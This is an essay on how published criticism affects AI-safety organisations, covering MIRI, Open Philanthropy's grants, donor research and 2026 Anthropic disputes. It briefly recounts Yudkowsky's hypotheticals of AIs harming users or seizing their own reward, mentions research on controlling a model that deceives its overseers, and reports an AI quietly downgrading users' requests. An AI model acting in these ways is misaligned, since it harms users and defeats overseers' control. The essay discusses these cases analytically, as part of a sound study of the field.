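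Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique, and then argued that a tool is simple only when described in English. Google Maps doesn't compare every possible route. It uses shortcuts in its search, and the route it finds depends partly on which ones the programmers chose. An AI working on a much harder problem could consider only a tiny fraction of possible plans, so its suggestions would depend on how it searched as well as what its users wanted.

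The users would then have to judge the plan. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI recommends a DNA sequence that will supposedly produce a protein that cures cancer. The users ask why it will work, but they cannot verify that the protein will fold as the AI predicts. They have to trust the AI or give up the cure. Having humans carry out the plan makes little difference if they don't understand it.

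Telling the AI to explain itself would not necessarily help. Yudkowsky adapted a reader's example in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The designers have told the AI to give explanations that turn out to be accurate, so it answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

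So a safe tool would need people who could tell from the mathematics of a design what it would do. The institute wanted to train these specialists, and Yudkowsky thought most of their skills would be equally useful for agents. He also denied that the institute had been negligent, since well-known AI researchers had proposed many different "obvious" solutions and the leading textbook did not mention tool AI as one of them. Most software also leaves fewer decisions to the user than Google Maps does. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without input from the driver, and trading programs buy shares faster than anyone could approve the orders.

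Karnofsky then proposed a test case in the comments, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal AI with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had said that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its own reward button, and that Hutter had come to see this after talking to people from the institute. Karnofsky suggested a version that would calculate the best plan, print it and answer questions about its effects, but have no means of carrying it out. People would adjust the goal until the plans looked safe.

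Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only what its sensors will register. It does so by combining a vast number of programs, and nobody knows how any of them represents the world. Its designers can therefore give it the goal of producing a certain camera image, but not the goal of bringing about what the image is supposed to show. Nobody had worked out how to give such a machine a goal about the outside world, though Karnofsky's proposal assumed that someone had.

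Yudkowsky was right on the important point that removing the last step, in which the machine acts, does not make a plan safe if people cannot understand it. But he had not shown that tools were no safer than agents, and he left open whether a tool might be the best design. Karnofsky's point about reckless builders also had some force. Muehlhauser argued that even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Yet the seventh team would presumably ignore the institute's theory too. The theory would then help only if someone else had already used it to build a Friendly AI that could stop them. Muehlhauser hoped for this, but Karnofsky thought it would probably end in disaster.

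### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, saw a draft of Karnofsky's post before publication, an early case of the advance notice some people now expect critics to give. In a response at the top of the post, he said he considered the complaints "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour, because people who admit a problem are more likely to fix it.

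In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011, when the institute hired him and Louie Helm, its director of development. Before then it had no strategic plan and no working donor database, had published very few peer-reviewed papers and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. It now had a plan and a database, published monthly progress reports, and expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all its previous years together. He wrote that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function" and that many of the remedies were in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He had no management experience when he became director in November 2011. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

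Muehlhauser also revealed that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside, and that he was not the only one there who did. Insiders therefore had the same doubts as the institute's critics while donors, who could not know about these doubts, were still giving. He said so publicly only after he had begun to fix the problems and someone else had published the criticism.

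Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) followed in July. He conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, though as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get them. He also conceded that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He explained that two former employees had committed the theft and that the institute had won court judgments for the full amount but had recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

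He did not accept that donors should withhold their money. The institute already had supporters, staff and experience, so he thought reforming it would be easier than starting a new group. Yudkowsky made a stronger version of this argument in the comments on the original post. He admitted that neither he nor the people he had hoped would run the organisation had managed to do so, but said it had survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, since many of his reforms had cost almost nothing and the institute could have made them years earlier. Both may be right, because the donations had kept the institute open until it could hire a better manager, even though they had not improved its management before then.

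The debate also settled a smaller question of fact. Muehlhauser had warned that the administrators of a donor-advised fund might not follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky named three large providers that he doubted would overrule a donor, and Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

### From critic to funder

In 2013, the year it became MIRI, the institute turned from spreading its ideas to technical research. Karnofsky kept talking to its leaders. Open Philanthropy (2013) published notes of an October 2013 conversation in which he pressed them on who was doing what. Yudkowsky was about to write up a list of open problems as quickly as he could, while Muehlhauser and others ran the administration and organised research workshops. This was much closer to the concentrated effort Karnofsky had found missing.

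In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from doubting work on the dangers of AI to advocating it. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that MIRI had improved its operations, had dealt with some of his criticisms, particularly of its lack of focus, and seemed better run than he would have predicted.

Karnofsky had also changed his view of tools. Researchers had become excited about deep learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data instead of following written rules, and about reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Both methods made it very hard to see how a program had reached its answer, whereas he had imagined a tool whose reasoning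 people could inspect. He had always known these outcomes were possible but had thought them unlikely. He still saw some promise in tools, but thought the approach more likely to prove unworkable than he had before.

He did not feel he had been careless or stubborn. He had talked to the institute's defenders at length and understood their case, and he believed new observations had gradually changed his mind. The main one was about experts' silence, which he had mistaken for a sign of strong counterarguments.

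Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, began funding MIRI the same year. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, record five grants.

| Date of award | Amount | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year of general support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years of general support |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends and guidance for programmers who wanted to move into AI safety |
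| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years of general support, including an addition in November 2019 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years of general support |

MIRI (2016) described the first grant as its largest so far. In 2020, MIRI estimated that the last grant and the remainder of an earlier one would cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. The last grant included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange.

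Open Philanthropy made the first grant despite "strong reservations" about the research, so these sums do not show that MIRI had won the argument. Between them, four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed five recent pieces of work that MIRI had chosen, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research plan. They mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers judged the five pieces together to be roughly what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student after one to three years of unsupervised work. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

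Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the smaller sum partly because it might have misjudged the research, partly because MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right goals years before almost anyone else, and partly to compensate the staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject. Jonah S. had made much the same objection on LessWrong six years earlier.

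The much larger 2017 grant followed a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy (2017) sceptical, but it now had better reason to think the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy saw the arguments on each side much as before and based the amounts on a committee's combined judgements.

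### What the post caused

The institute became better run, and the critic's organisation became a major funder. We can credit the post with these results only if we can show that they would not have happened without it.

Most of the management reforms fail this test because they came before Karnofsky's post. Willey had started monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December. Muehlhauser became director six months before the post and had made most of the changes on his list by the time it appeared. A commenter who had seen the same pattern at several other charities thought the institute quite normal, since small groups of enthusiasts often take years to become professional organisations and then feel stupid for not having done it sooner.

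Private criticism may have contributed. At the end of the 2011 interview, the staff agreed they were looking for ways to prove themselves to outsiders such as Karnofsky, and the institute later published more papers. But they had said in the same interview that they were already trying to do this. When Muehlhauser described how he had fixed the institute, he credited books and the advice of people who had solved the same problems, not pressure from GiveWell.

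The post's effect on the institute's move to full-time research in 2013 is harder to judge. The move came after the post and addressed one of its complaints. However, the staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that they were preparing to form a research team, and Muehlhauser explained in 2012 that until very recently they had lacked the money and public interest to start one. The institute was probably already moving toward full-time research. The post may have sped up the change, but neither side has claimed that it did.

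If Karnofsky's critique drove donors away from the institute, the damage did not last. The institute spent about $500,000 in 2011 and $1.65 million in 2015. It might have grown even faster without the critique, but we can't tell from its income alone, because interest in the dangers of AI also grew a great deal over those years, especially after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

The post contributed little to the later grants. Karnofsky attributed his change of mind mainly to a conference in early 2015, the reception of *Superintelligence* and what he learned about machine learning. He did not list the institute's replies to his critique among his main reasons. Open Philanthropy reported that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate the dangers of AI, but these conversations began before the post and continued after it. Karnofsky might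 well have had them without publishing.

The post's clearest effect was to make the institute answer. Karnofsky had set out the tool idea in his published exchange with Tallinn in 2011, and a year later he could find no clear reply from the institute. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky at length within about a month of the LessWrong post, and Muehlhauser answered his other objections a month after that. Muehlhauser also publicly explained the theft in more detail, after Karnofsky had complained that a fuller explanation was missing. Donors could now compare the two sides on each point and read the director's own description of how badly the institute had been run.

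Publication alone does not explain the difference, since the 2011 transcript was also public. The new post was better organised, and Karnofsky put it where the institute's supporters would see it. He also had a standing that earlier critics lacked. In the comments, one reader complained that similar criticism by people without such credentials had gone almost unnoticed. Another said that most of the points had been circulating on the site for years and that the post mainly summed up what many readers already thought. Muehlhauser disputed the charge of bias and linked to critical posts that readers had rated highly. A 2010 post by Jonah S., who had no official position, had also attracted attention, but it did not lead the institute to write two formal replies, as Karnofsky's did.

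Karnofsky also had help from less prominent critics. He thanked Alexander Kruel, the donor who had written to well-known outsiders about the institute, for comments on a draft. Cari Tuna and Dario Amodei had also read a draft. Tuna's foundation later paid for most of the grants to MIRI, and Amodei was one of the four technical advisers in the 2016 review and later co-founded Anthropic. Some of the people whose opinions mattered most to the institute's future therefore knew Karnofsky's objections before the public did. Small donors had no way to learn of them until he published.

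### Right about management, wrong about tools

The institute could easily check the criticisms of its management because it knew how much money it had lost, how few papers it had published and whether it had a plan. Its director confirmed the main complaints as soon as they appeared. Karnofsky had reached his conclusions from public information alone, which suggests that a careful outsider can sometimes judge how well an AI-safety organisation is run.

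Nobody could check the claim about tools in the same way, because it concerned machines that did not exist. Karnofsky was largely wrong about how easy they would be to build and inspect, and he recognised this only about three years later, after the technology had changed. He was still partly right, since he had never denied that AI could be dangerous and had predicted that the institute's theory would probably prove irrelevant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that the theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced very powerful AI within 20 years. MIRI later stopped making technical research its main work.

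A reader in 2012 could not be sure which objections would hold up. Someone who trusted Karnofsky on the theft and the missing accounts might easily have trusted him on tools as well, although being right about the first was hardly evidence that he was right about the second. His advice did limit the harm a mistake could do, since money in a donor-advised fund would still be available for AI safety once he changed his mind. Because Karnofsky had published each objection separately, with his reasons, Muehlhauser could accept the criticisms of management while Yudkowsky attacked the argument about tools. If Karnofsky had announced only that GiveWell did not recommend the institute, neither would have known what to answer.

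## Whether donors and organisations act on published criticism

The Singularity Institute formally replied twice to Karnofsky's criticism, but he advised donors for a living, and most critics have no such position. Publishing an objection lowers existential risk only if somebody acts on it. Donors can move their money, the organisation can correct itself, or outsiders such as journalists, regulators and rivals can intervene. Research on donors covers thousands of charities but has no separate results for those that work on AI. The evidence on the other two routes comes from individual disputes, several of them from 2026.

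### When a charity gains or loses a star

Much of the research on donors uses ratings from Charity Navigator, the largest American charity evaluator, which gives charities between zero and four stars. Removing a star is a crude way to publish the criticism that a charity is worse than people may have thought.

Prakash and Szper (2011), in *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation*, followed 90 nonprofits in Washington State from 2004 to 2007. Changes in their ratings tended not to affect how much donors gave. The ten charities they interviewed believed that donors judged them by familiarity, word of mouth and local visibility. Donations vary for many other reasons, so a study of 90 charities could easily have missed an effect of a few per cent. The donors themselves might also have given different answers from the charities.

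Any comparison of this kind has the problem that four-star charities may raise more than three-star ones because they are better run or better known, whatever their stars. A larger study, Yörük's *Charity Ratings* (2016), avoided this problem by using the fixed cut-offs at which Charity Navigator converts each charity's numerical score into stars. A charity just above a cut-off is almost the same as one just below it, but has an extra star. If donations jump at the cut-off, the star is the likely cause. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*.

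Yörük applied it to 5,400 charities and found that ratings generally had a small and often statistically insignificant effect on contributions. But for relatively small charities, an extra star was associated with 19.5% more in contributions. For a charity that raises $1 million a year, that would be $195,000, enough to pay a researcher or two. Ratings may matter more for obscure charities because donors know little else about them, whereas they have probably already made up their minds about famous ones.

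In *Navigating the Notches*, Mayo (2021) studied how both charities and donors responded to the star system. In an article for The Conversation, Mayo reported on roughly 9,000 charities rated between 2002 and 2019. Donations rose by about 6% when a charity went from two stars to three or from three to four, but donors did not reward improvements at lower ratings. Mayo also warned that charities might game the system. If some adjust their accounts to finish just above a cut-off, they are no longer comparable to the charities just below it, which makes the effect of the extra star harder to measure. Those charities would also have responded to criticism without getting any better.

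*Nonprofit watchdogs* (2011), which used three waves of an American survey of donors, found that 77.6% did not consult online evaluators before giving. Those who did were likely to give large sums or be involved in advocacy. This is compatible with Mayo's 6%, because a minority of donors can supply much of the money.

AI-safety charities are mostly small, and much of their money comes from a few large donors who read a good deal. In both respects they resemble the cases in which ratings matter most. However, Prakash and Szper concluded that the ratings gave donors the wrong kind of information, since they showed how charities allocated their funds when donors wanted to know whether the work was effective. A good critique of an AI-safety organisation addresses its effectiveness, so it might affect donations more than a star rating does. Its effect might also be smaller, because anyone can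 take in a star rating at a glance and few people will finish a 10,000-word post.

Averages are also not very informative about a charity with one dominant funder, as MIRI had in 2020. Such a charity's income can halve if a critique persuades that funder, but may barely change if the critique persuades only the small donors.

### Scandals, and who else pays for them

Losing a star is mild compared with a public accusation of wrongdoing. *Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviews research on such accusations and proposes a framework for it. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared nonprofits with businesses. According to UQ Business School's *Why not-for-profit organisations trigger more negative reactions from consumers than commercial businesses* (2020), people react more strongly to an ethical breach when a nonprofit commits it. A safety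 charity may therefore lose more from an accusation of misconduct than an AI company would, even though the company may be able to do more damage.

Supporters may stop donating to an organisation but keep working for it. ERNOP (2026), a European network for research on philanthropy, summarised a study of how volunteers respond to scandals. The moral seriousness of the scandal directly affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their volunteering. If paid researchers behave similarly, a criticised organisation will lose donations before it loses staff. They may well not, because a researcher who leaves gives up a salary and a volunteer does not.

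A scandal can also hurt charities that had nothing to do with it. Greg Mortenson's bestseller *Three Cups of Tea* brought a surge of donations to his charity, the Central Asia Institute. A few years later, critics alleged that parts of the book were inaccurate and that the charity had high overheads and mismanaged its funds. *Collective reputations*, a study that uses Charity Navigator's data, recounts that fundraising suffered at Mortenson's charity and at similar international development charities.

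In a Montana State University thesis, Pela (2024) looked for the opposite effect. Using the same method as Yörük, Pela found that a charity tended to receive less when its rivals had higher ratings. We would expect this if donors compare similar charities and switch to the better one, but Pela had difficulty substantiating the result.

The argument that silence raises existential risk works only if donors respond to criticism of one AI-safety organisation by giving to a better one. If they lose trust in the whole field instead, they may stop funding it, and the critic may have reduced the amount of safety work. Their response probably depends on the objection. An allegation of fraud gives donors a reason to doubt every similar charity, while a claim that another group does the same work better also tells them where to send their money.

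### A leaked bill

Organisations can also correct themselves while their donors continue to support them. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI-safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Within four days, Anthropic promised to change the draft.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure,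 outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The draft let evaluators certify themselves and allowed AI companies to pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

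Anthropic at first defended the draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Then Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied to what he saw as the four main criticisms. He promised to clarify in the wording on state laws that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for damage and injury, but he offered only further discussion of these and of the court's powers.

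Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, went through Cimino's reply point by point. He thought Cimino had addressed particular peripheral complaints but had not recognised the central problem. Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI would be irreversible.

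The evidence that criticism caused the change is unusually good here. Anthropic reversed its position on one point within days, and the person who announced the change listed the criticisms he was answering. But the critics got only a promise to redraft one part of a discussion document, and the part they cared about most remained unresolved. They also depended on whoever had given the draft to Politico. Bullock and Hashim could read the exact words they objected to, but outsiders who suspect that a charity has a bad research plan can rarely do the same.

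Anthropic had made a similar retreat in June. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company agreed to inform people when its AI rejected or downgraded their requests because of national-security concerns. Previously, the AI had rejected or downgraded them without saying so. Disclosing the restriction was a much smaller concession than removing it would have been.

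### Critics with a key to the building

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, is an unusual critic of Anthropic because the company shows it confidential material. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and did not think the evidence supported that conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR considered the survey too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

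METR published two versions of its review. The first covered the report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipated the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the criticism was about to change. METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because other evidence from after the model's release suggested that the model could not do such research. Someone who heard only that METR had found the report inadequate might have thought METR considered the model dangerous, which it did not.

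A dispute in November concerned a more important number, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as large but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

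METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, a filing for investors, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have influenced this statement, but a company about to sell shares to the public has other reasons to disclose such things.

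METR gave up some control over what it could publish in exchange for access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an earlier review, which covered a different part of the August report. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions.

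This arrangement lies between private and open criticism. The public gets a verdict that no outsider could have reached, but other critics can't test the parts whose evidence is missing. METR reduces this problem by telling readers how much Anthropic removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material.

### Smaller organisations and disputes about purpose

Charities have made similar concessions without pressure from a national newspaper. In 2023 members of the EA Forum criticised the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, for its enthusiastic recommendation of StrongMinds, which treats depression. JWS, a forum user who followed the argument, recalled an early estimate that StrongMinds did about ten times as much good as giving out the same money as cash. GiveWell's best guess seemed to be 2.3 times as much. The institute's head apologised for claiming too much.

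JWS thought the criticism was too harsh, and complained that many people had voted comments down without explaining why. Another user pointed out that some members' votes count for much more than others', so a small faction can look like a consensus. The institute would have had good reason to take broad disapproval more seriously than that of a few members with heavily weighted votes, but it could not tell from the vote totals which it was facing.

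Critics have had less success when they object to an organisation's whole direction. In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and had received money from safety funders, to found Mechanize. The company aimed to help automate all work. Critics complained that safety funders had paid to train people who were now speeding up AI. The founders defended their plan and went ahead. Investors funded Mechanize, so the critics had no donations to threaten, and the founders wanted the outcome the critics feared.

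Organisations sometimes change direction after criticism, but it is hard to show that the criticism was the cause. In 2023 anonymous researchers calling themselves Omega published long critiques of Redwood Research, a charity, and Conjecture, a company. They argued that Redwood had too few experienced machine-learning researchers and had produced too little for the money it received. They also questioned Conjecture's research and leadership. By the end of that year Redwood was publishing on "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to deceive its overseers, and researchers in the field now know Redwood mainly for this work. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, has put much of his effort into campaigning against superintelligence. Redwood may have changed because of the critique, because its earlier research had disappointed its own staff, or because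 it found a better idea.

| Dispute | Allegation | Who answered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | It would make dangerous models harder to stop | The head of federal affairs | A promise to rewrite the wording on state laws |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Weak evidence and a miscounted survey answer | Anthropic, which planned amendments | METR expected a corrected public version |
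| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | It understated how much AI was speeding up research | Anthropic, which redacted much of the companion assessment | The public got a higher estimate without most of the evidence |
| Happier Lives Institute, 2023 | It oversold a charity | Its head | An apology |
| Epoch and Mechanize, 2025 | Safety money had trained people who would speed up AI | Mechanize's founders | Mechanize went ahead |

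The successful critics mostly asked for something specific that the organisation could fix quickly, such as a clause or a survey count. They could also point to the organisation's own text. To act on criticism of a hopeless research programme, an AI-safety charity would have to admit that years of work had been a mistake and perhaps dismiss the people who did it. These disputes give little reason to expect a single critique to lead to such a change, although this kind would matter most for existential risk.

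### A resignation in public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI could do. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

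The announcement set off a flood of messages inside the company, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). News organisations in several countries covered it. Hubinger's reply was probably more useful than the resignation to readers with no contacts at Anthropic, because a departing employee may be mistaken or aggrieved, and Hubinger, a senior colleague who was staying, confirmed the main charge.

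In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Coxon's resignation may have influenced him, but Brinsa's account of the call attributes it to AI increasingly building the next generation of AI. Coxon was also not the first to leave publicly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had reported in February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had quit with warnings within the same week. Amodei may have been responding to these departures, to what he saw inside the company, or to something else.

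Press attention also does not amount to intervention by outsiders, which requires a regulator to open an inquiry or a customer to leave. Anthropic's AI bill gave critics a more direct hold over the company, because it needed members of Congress to adopt its proposals and critics could speak to the same members. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long seen as promoting safety that was now on the defensive. Critics of a small charity have less leverage, because it has no bill before Congress and few reporters would cover a resignation from it.

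### The criticism nobody remembers

People seldom write about criticism that had no effect, such as a post that drew a few comments and no reply, so a collection of well-known disputes will make criticism look more effective than it is.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that critics publish 100 serious objections and ten lead to a change. A later researcher can find all ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Criticism then seems to have worked in ten of 19 cases, or 53%, when the true figure is 10%. The disputes described here have this problem, and Anthropic's share of them makes it worse, because reporters watch the company closely and it has a reputation for safety to protect.

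This problem affects the rating studies much less, because Yörük and Mayo included charities whether or not their donors reacted. That is a reason to give the modest effects they found more weight than a handful of vivid cases. Researchers could study AI-safety organisations in the same way by listing every critical post on the EA Forum in a given year and following each criticised organisation for several years, whether or not it replied.

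Such a study would still miss some of the benefits of open criticism. An organisation may drop a project after reading an objection and never mention the critic. Another may keep better accounts from the start because it saw the Singularity Institute criticised over its stolen money, so no one will have a reason to write the same critique of it.

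## How published criticism can harm existential-risk work

Public criticism can take up an AI-safety organisation's time, reduce its funding and damage its reputation without improving it. If the organisation was lowering existential risk, a mistaken objection that drives away its donors will raise that risk again, much as silence about a bad organisation may. Even a correct objection can take more effort to answer than any resulting improvement is worth.

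### What a funder learned from the public

In 2007 Karnofsky accused foundations that kept their reasoning confidential of "mind-blowing arrogance". He believed useful knowledge was widely scattered, so a funder should explain itself to as many people as possible and invite disagreement. He also thought foundations had little to lose, because they didn't answer to the public.

Experience made Open Philanthropy more cautious about publishing. In *Challenges of Transparency* (2014), it described how slow explaining its work in public had been. Anything it wrote about a grant was also about the charity that received the money, so it let charities comment on drafts, and some took months to publish. Readers trusted its pages after checking an occasional claim, so careless pages could damage its credibility. It still thought openness was worthwhile despite these problems, partly because preparing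 a public explanation often exposed mistakes in its own reasoning.

It was especially hard to explain why philanthropists should fund work on the risks from advanced AI. In 2016 Karnofsky reported spending more than 70 hours on two blog posts about this, which gave only an outline because the full case depended on long conversations with experts. He also had to choose his words carefully, since some people would see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and others as obsessed with technology.

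Karnofsky (2017), in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, was surprised more by the small benefits of publishing his reasoning than by the costs. After nearly a decade of doing so, he struggled to think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had changed his views by raising something new and important. As in 2016, he credited most of the valuable criticism to a few well-informed people, and said they usually had some relationship with the organisation outside public debate. Other people's comments were often reasonable but familiar, or he could not make sense of them. He accepted that these people might sometimes be right and that he might be failing to learn from them.

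Karnofsky had come to see public argument as riskier than he once did. Open Philanthropy needed a good reputation to hire staff and get access to experts. He thought that many people looked for remarks to quote in bad faith, and that many others who saw the quotations would never correct their first impression. Careless public argument could also damage relations with the people who gave the best advice.

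He was explaining why a funder had become less open about its own decisions, but his experience also gives critics a reason to stay private. If an organisation's leaders learn little from public comments, an informed critic may achieve as much with an email and spare them a public reply. Elmore (2024), in *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, argued that even correct criticism is sometimes not worth the distraction from an organisation's main work. Answering a single critique usually takes little time. If a charity with ten researchers puts two of them on a reply for a fortnight, it loses less than 1% of its research time for the year. If it did this every month, it would lose about 10%.

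Karnofsky wrote that he would like more public criticism of Open Philanthropy, provided critics did not misrepresent it. If accurate criticism hurt its reputation among fair-minded people, he would normally consider the damage deserved. He could take this attitude partly because he felt free to ignore long critiques. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from a single foundation, whereas a charity that depends on many donors may lose them if it does not answer its critics.

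In the comments, one reader pointed out that he had mostly counted how public debate affected Open Philanthropy itself. This reader argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, it learns less from other people but they learn more from it. Several others replied that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved them a lot of time, in one case months. Criticism can also be more useful to outsiders than to the organisation being criticised. The organisation may already know about the problem a critic describes, as people at the Singularity Institute did in 2011, while its donors and job applicants do not.

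Another reader suspected that Karnofsky's way of sorting people hid some of the benefits, because someone might read the public material, get in touch privately and become one of the insiders whose advice he valued. Karnofsky agreed that this sometimes happened but thought he could attract such people without answering every public criticism.

Vipul Naik, who compiles public records of donations, complained that Karnofsky gave no example of harm that openness had done. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy had "incurred few costs from public discourse" and was trying to avoid risks it perceived. His fear of harm is therefore mostly a forecast, unlike his low opinion of the benefits, which rests on years of experience. His caution may have kept the harm small, but his account doesn't show whether it did.

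### When only the objectors speak

Published objections can also mislead people about how much support an organisation has. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, Yudkowsky (2009) recalled running an online fundraising appeal in the early years of an unnamed nonprofit, presumably the Singularity Institute. He sent the appeal to several mailing lists that reached most of the likely supporters, and almost immediately people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the nonprofit's mission, while others suggested better sources of money but did not offer to approach them.

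Meanwhile, donations were coming in, some with congratulations. One donor who gave $111.11 enclosed a cheerful note about deciding to give a little more. But none of them told the mailing lists, so as far as each donor knew, nobody else had given. When they next looked at the list, they found arguments for why they should have kept their money. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the yearly appeal at his childhood synagogue, where members encouraged others to give by calling out their pledges from their seats, and raised any objections at some other time.

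Published opinions can distort a reader's view of a charity when critics are more likely to post than supporters. Suppose that 100 people know a charity well, and that 80 approve of it and 20 disapprove. Half of those who disapprove post an objection, but only one in twenty of those who approve posts any praise. The public record then has ten objections and four messages of support. A reader who takes these as a fair sample will conclude that 71% of informed people disapprove, when the true figure is 20%. The reader could correct the mistake by dividing each number by the share of people who spoke (10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 and 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80), but would first have to know those shares.

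A donor who takes silence as approval makes the opposite mistake. Both mistakes come from misjudging who is likely to speak. Yudkowsky thought his audience of programmers and science-fiction readers admired clever objections and found open agreement embarrassing, so its silent members were mostly supporters. In an office where objecting might get someone fired, the silent people are more likely to be critics. Readers of a public forum could therefore underrate a charity that its own new recruits overrate.

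Yudkowsky did not report how much his appeal raised, and nobody knows how much more it would have raised if the donors had spoken up. The distortion also matters less to people who read the objections instead of counting them, because eighty friendly notes don't refute an objection that shows the charity's mission makes no sense.

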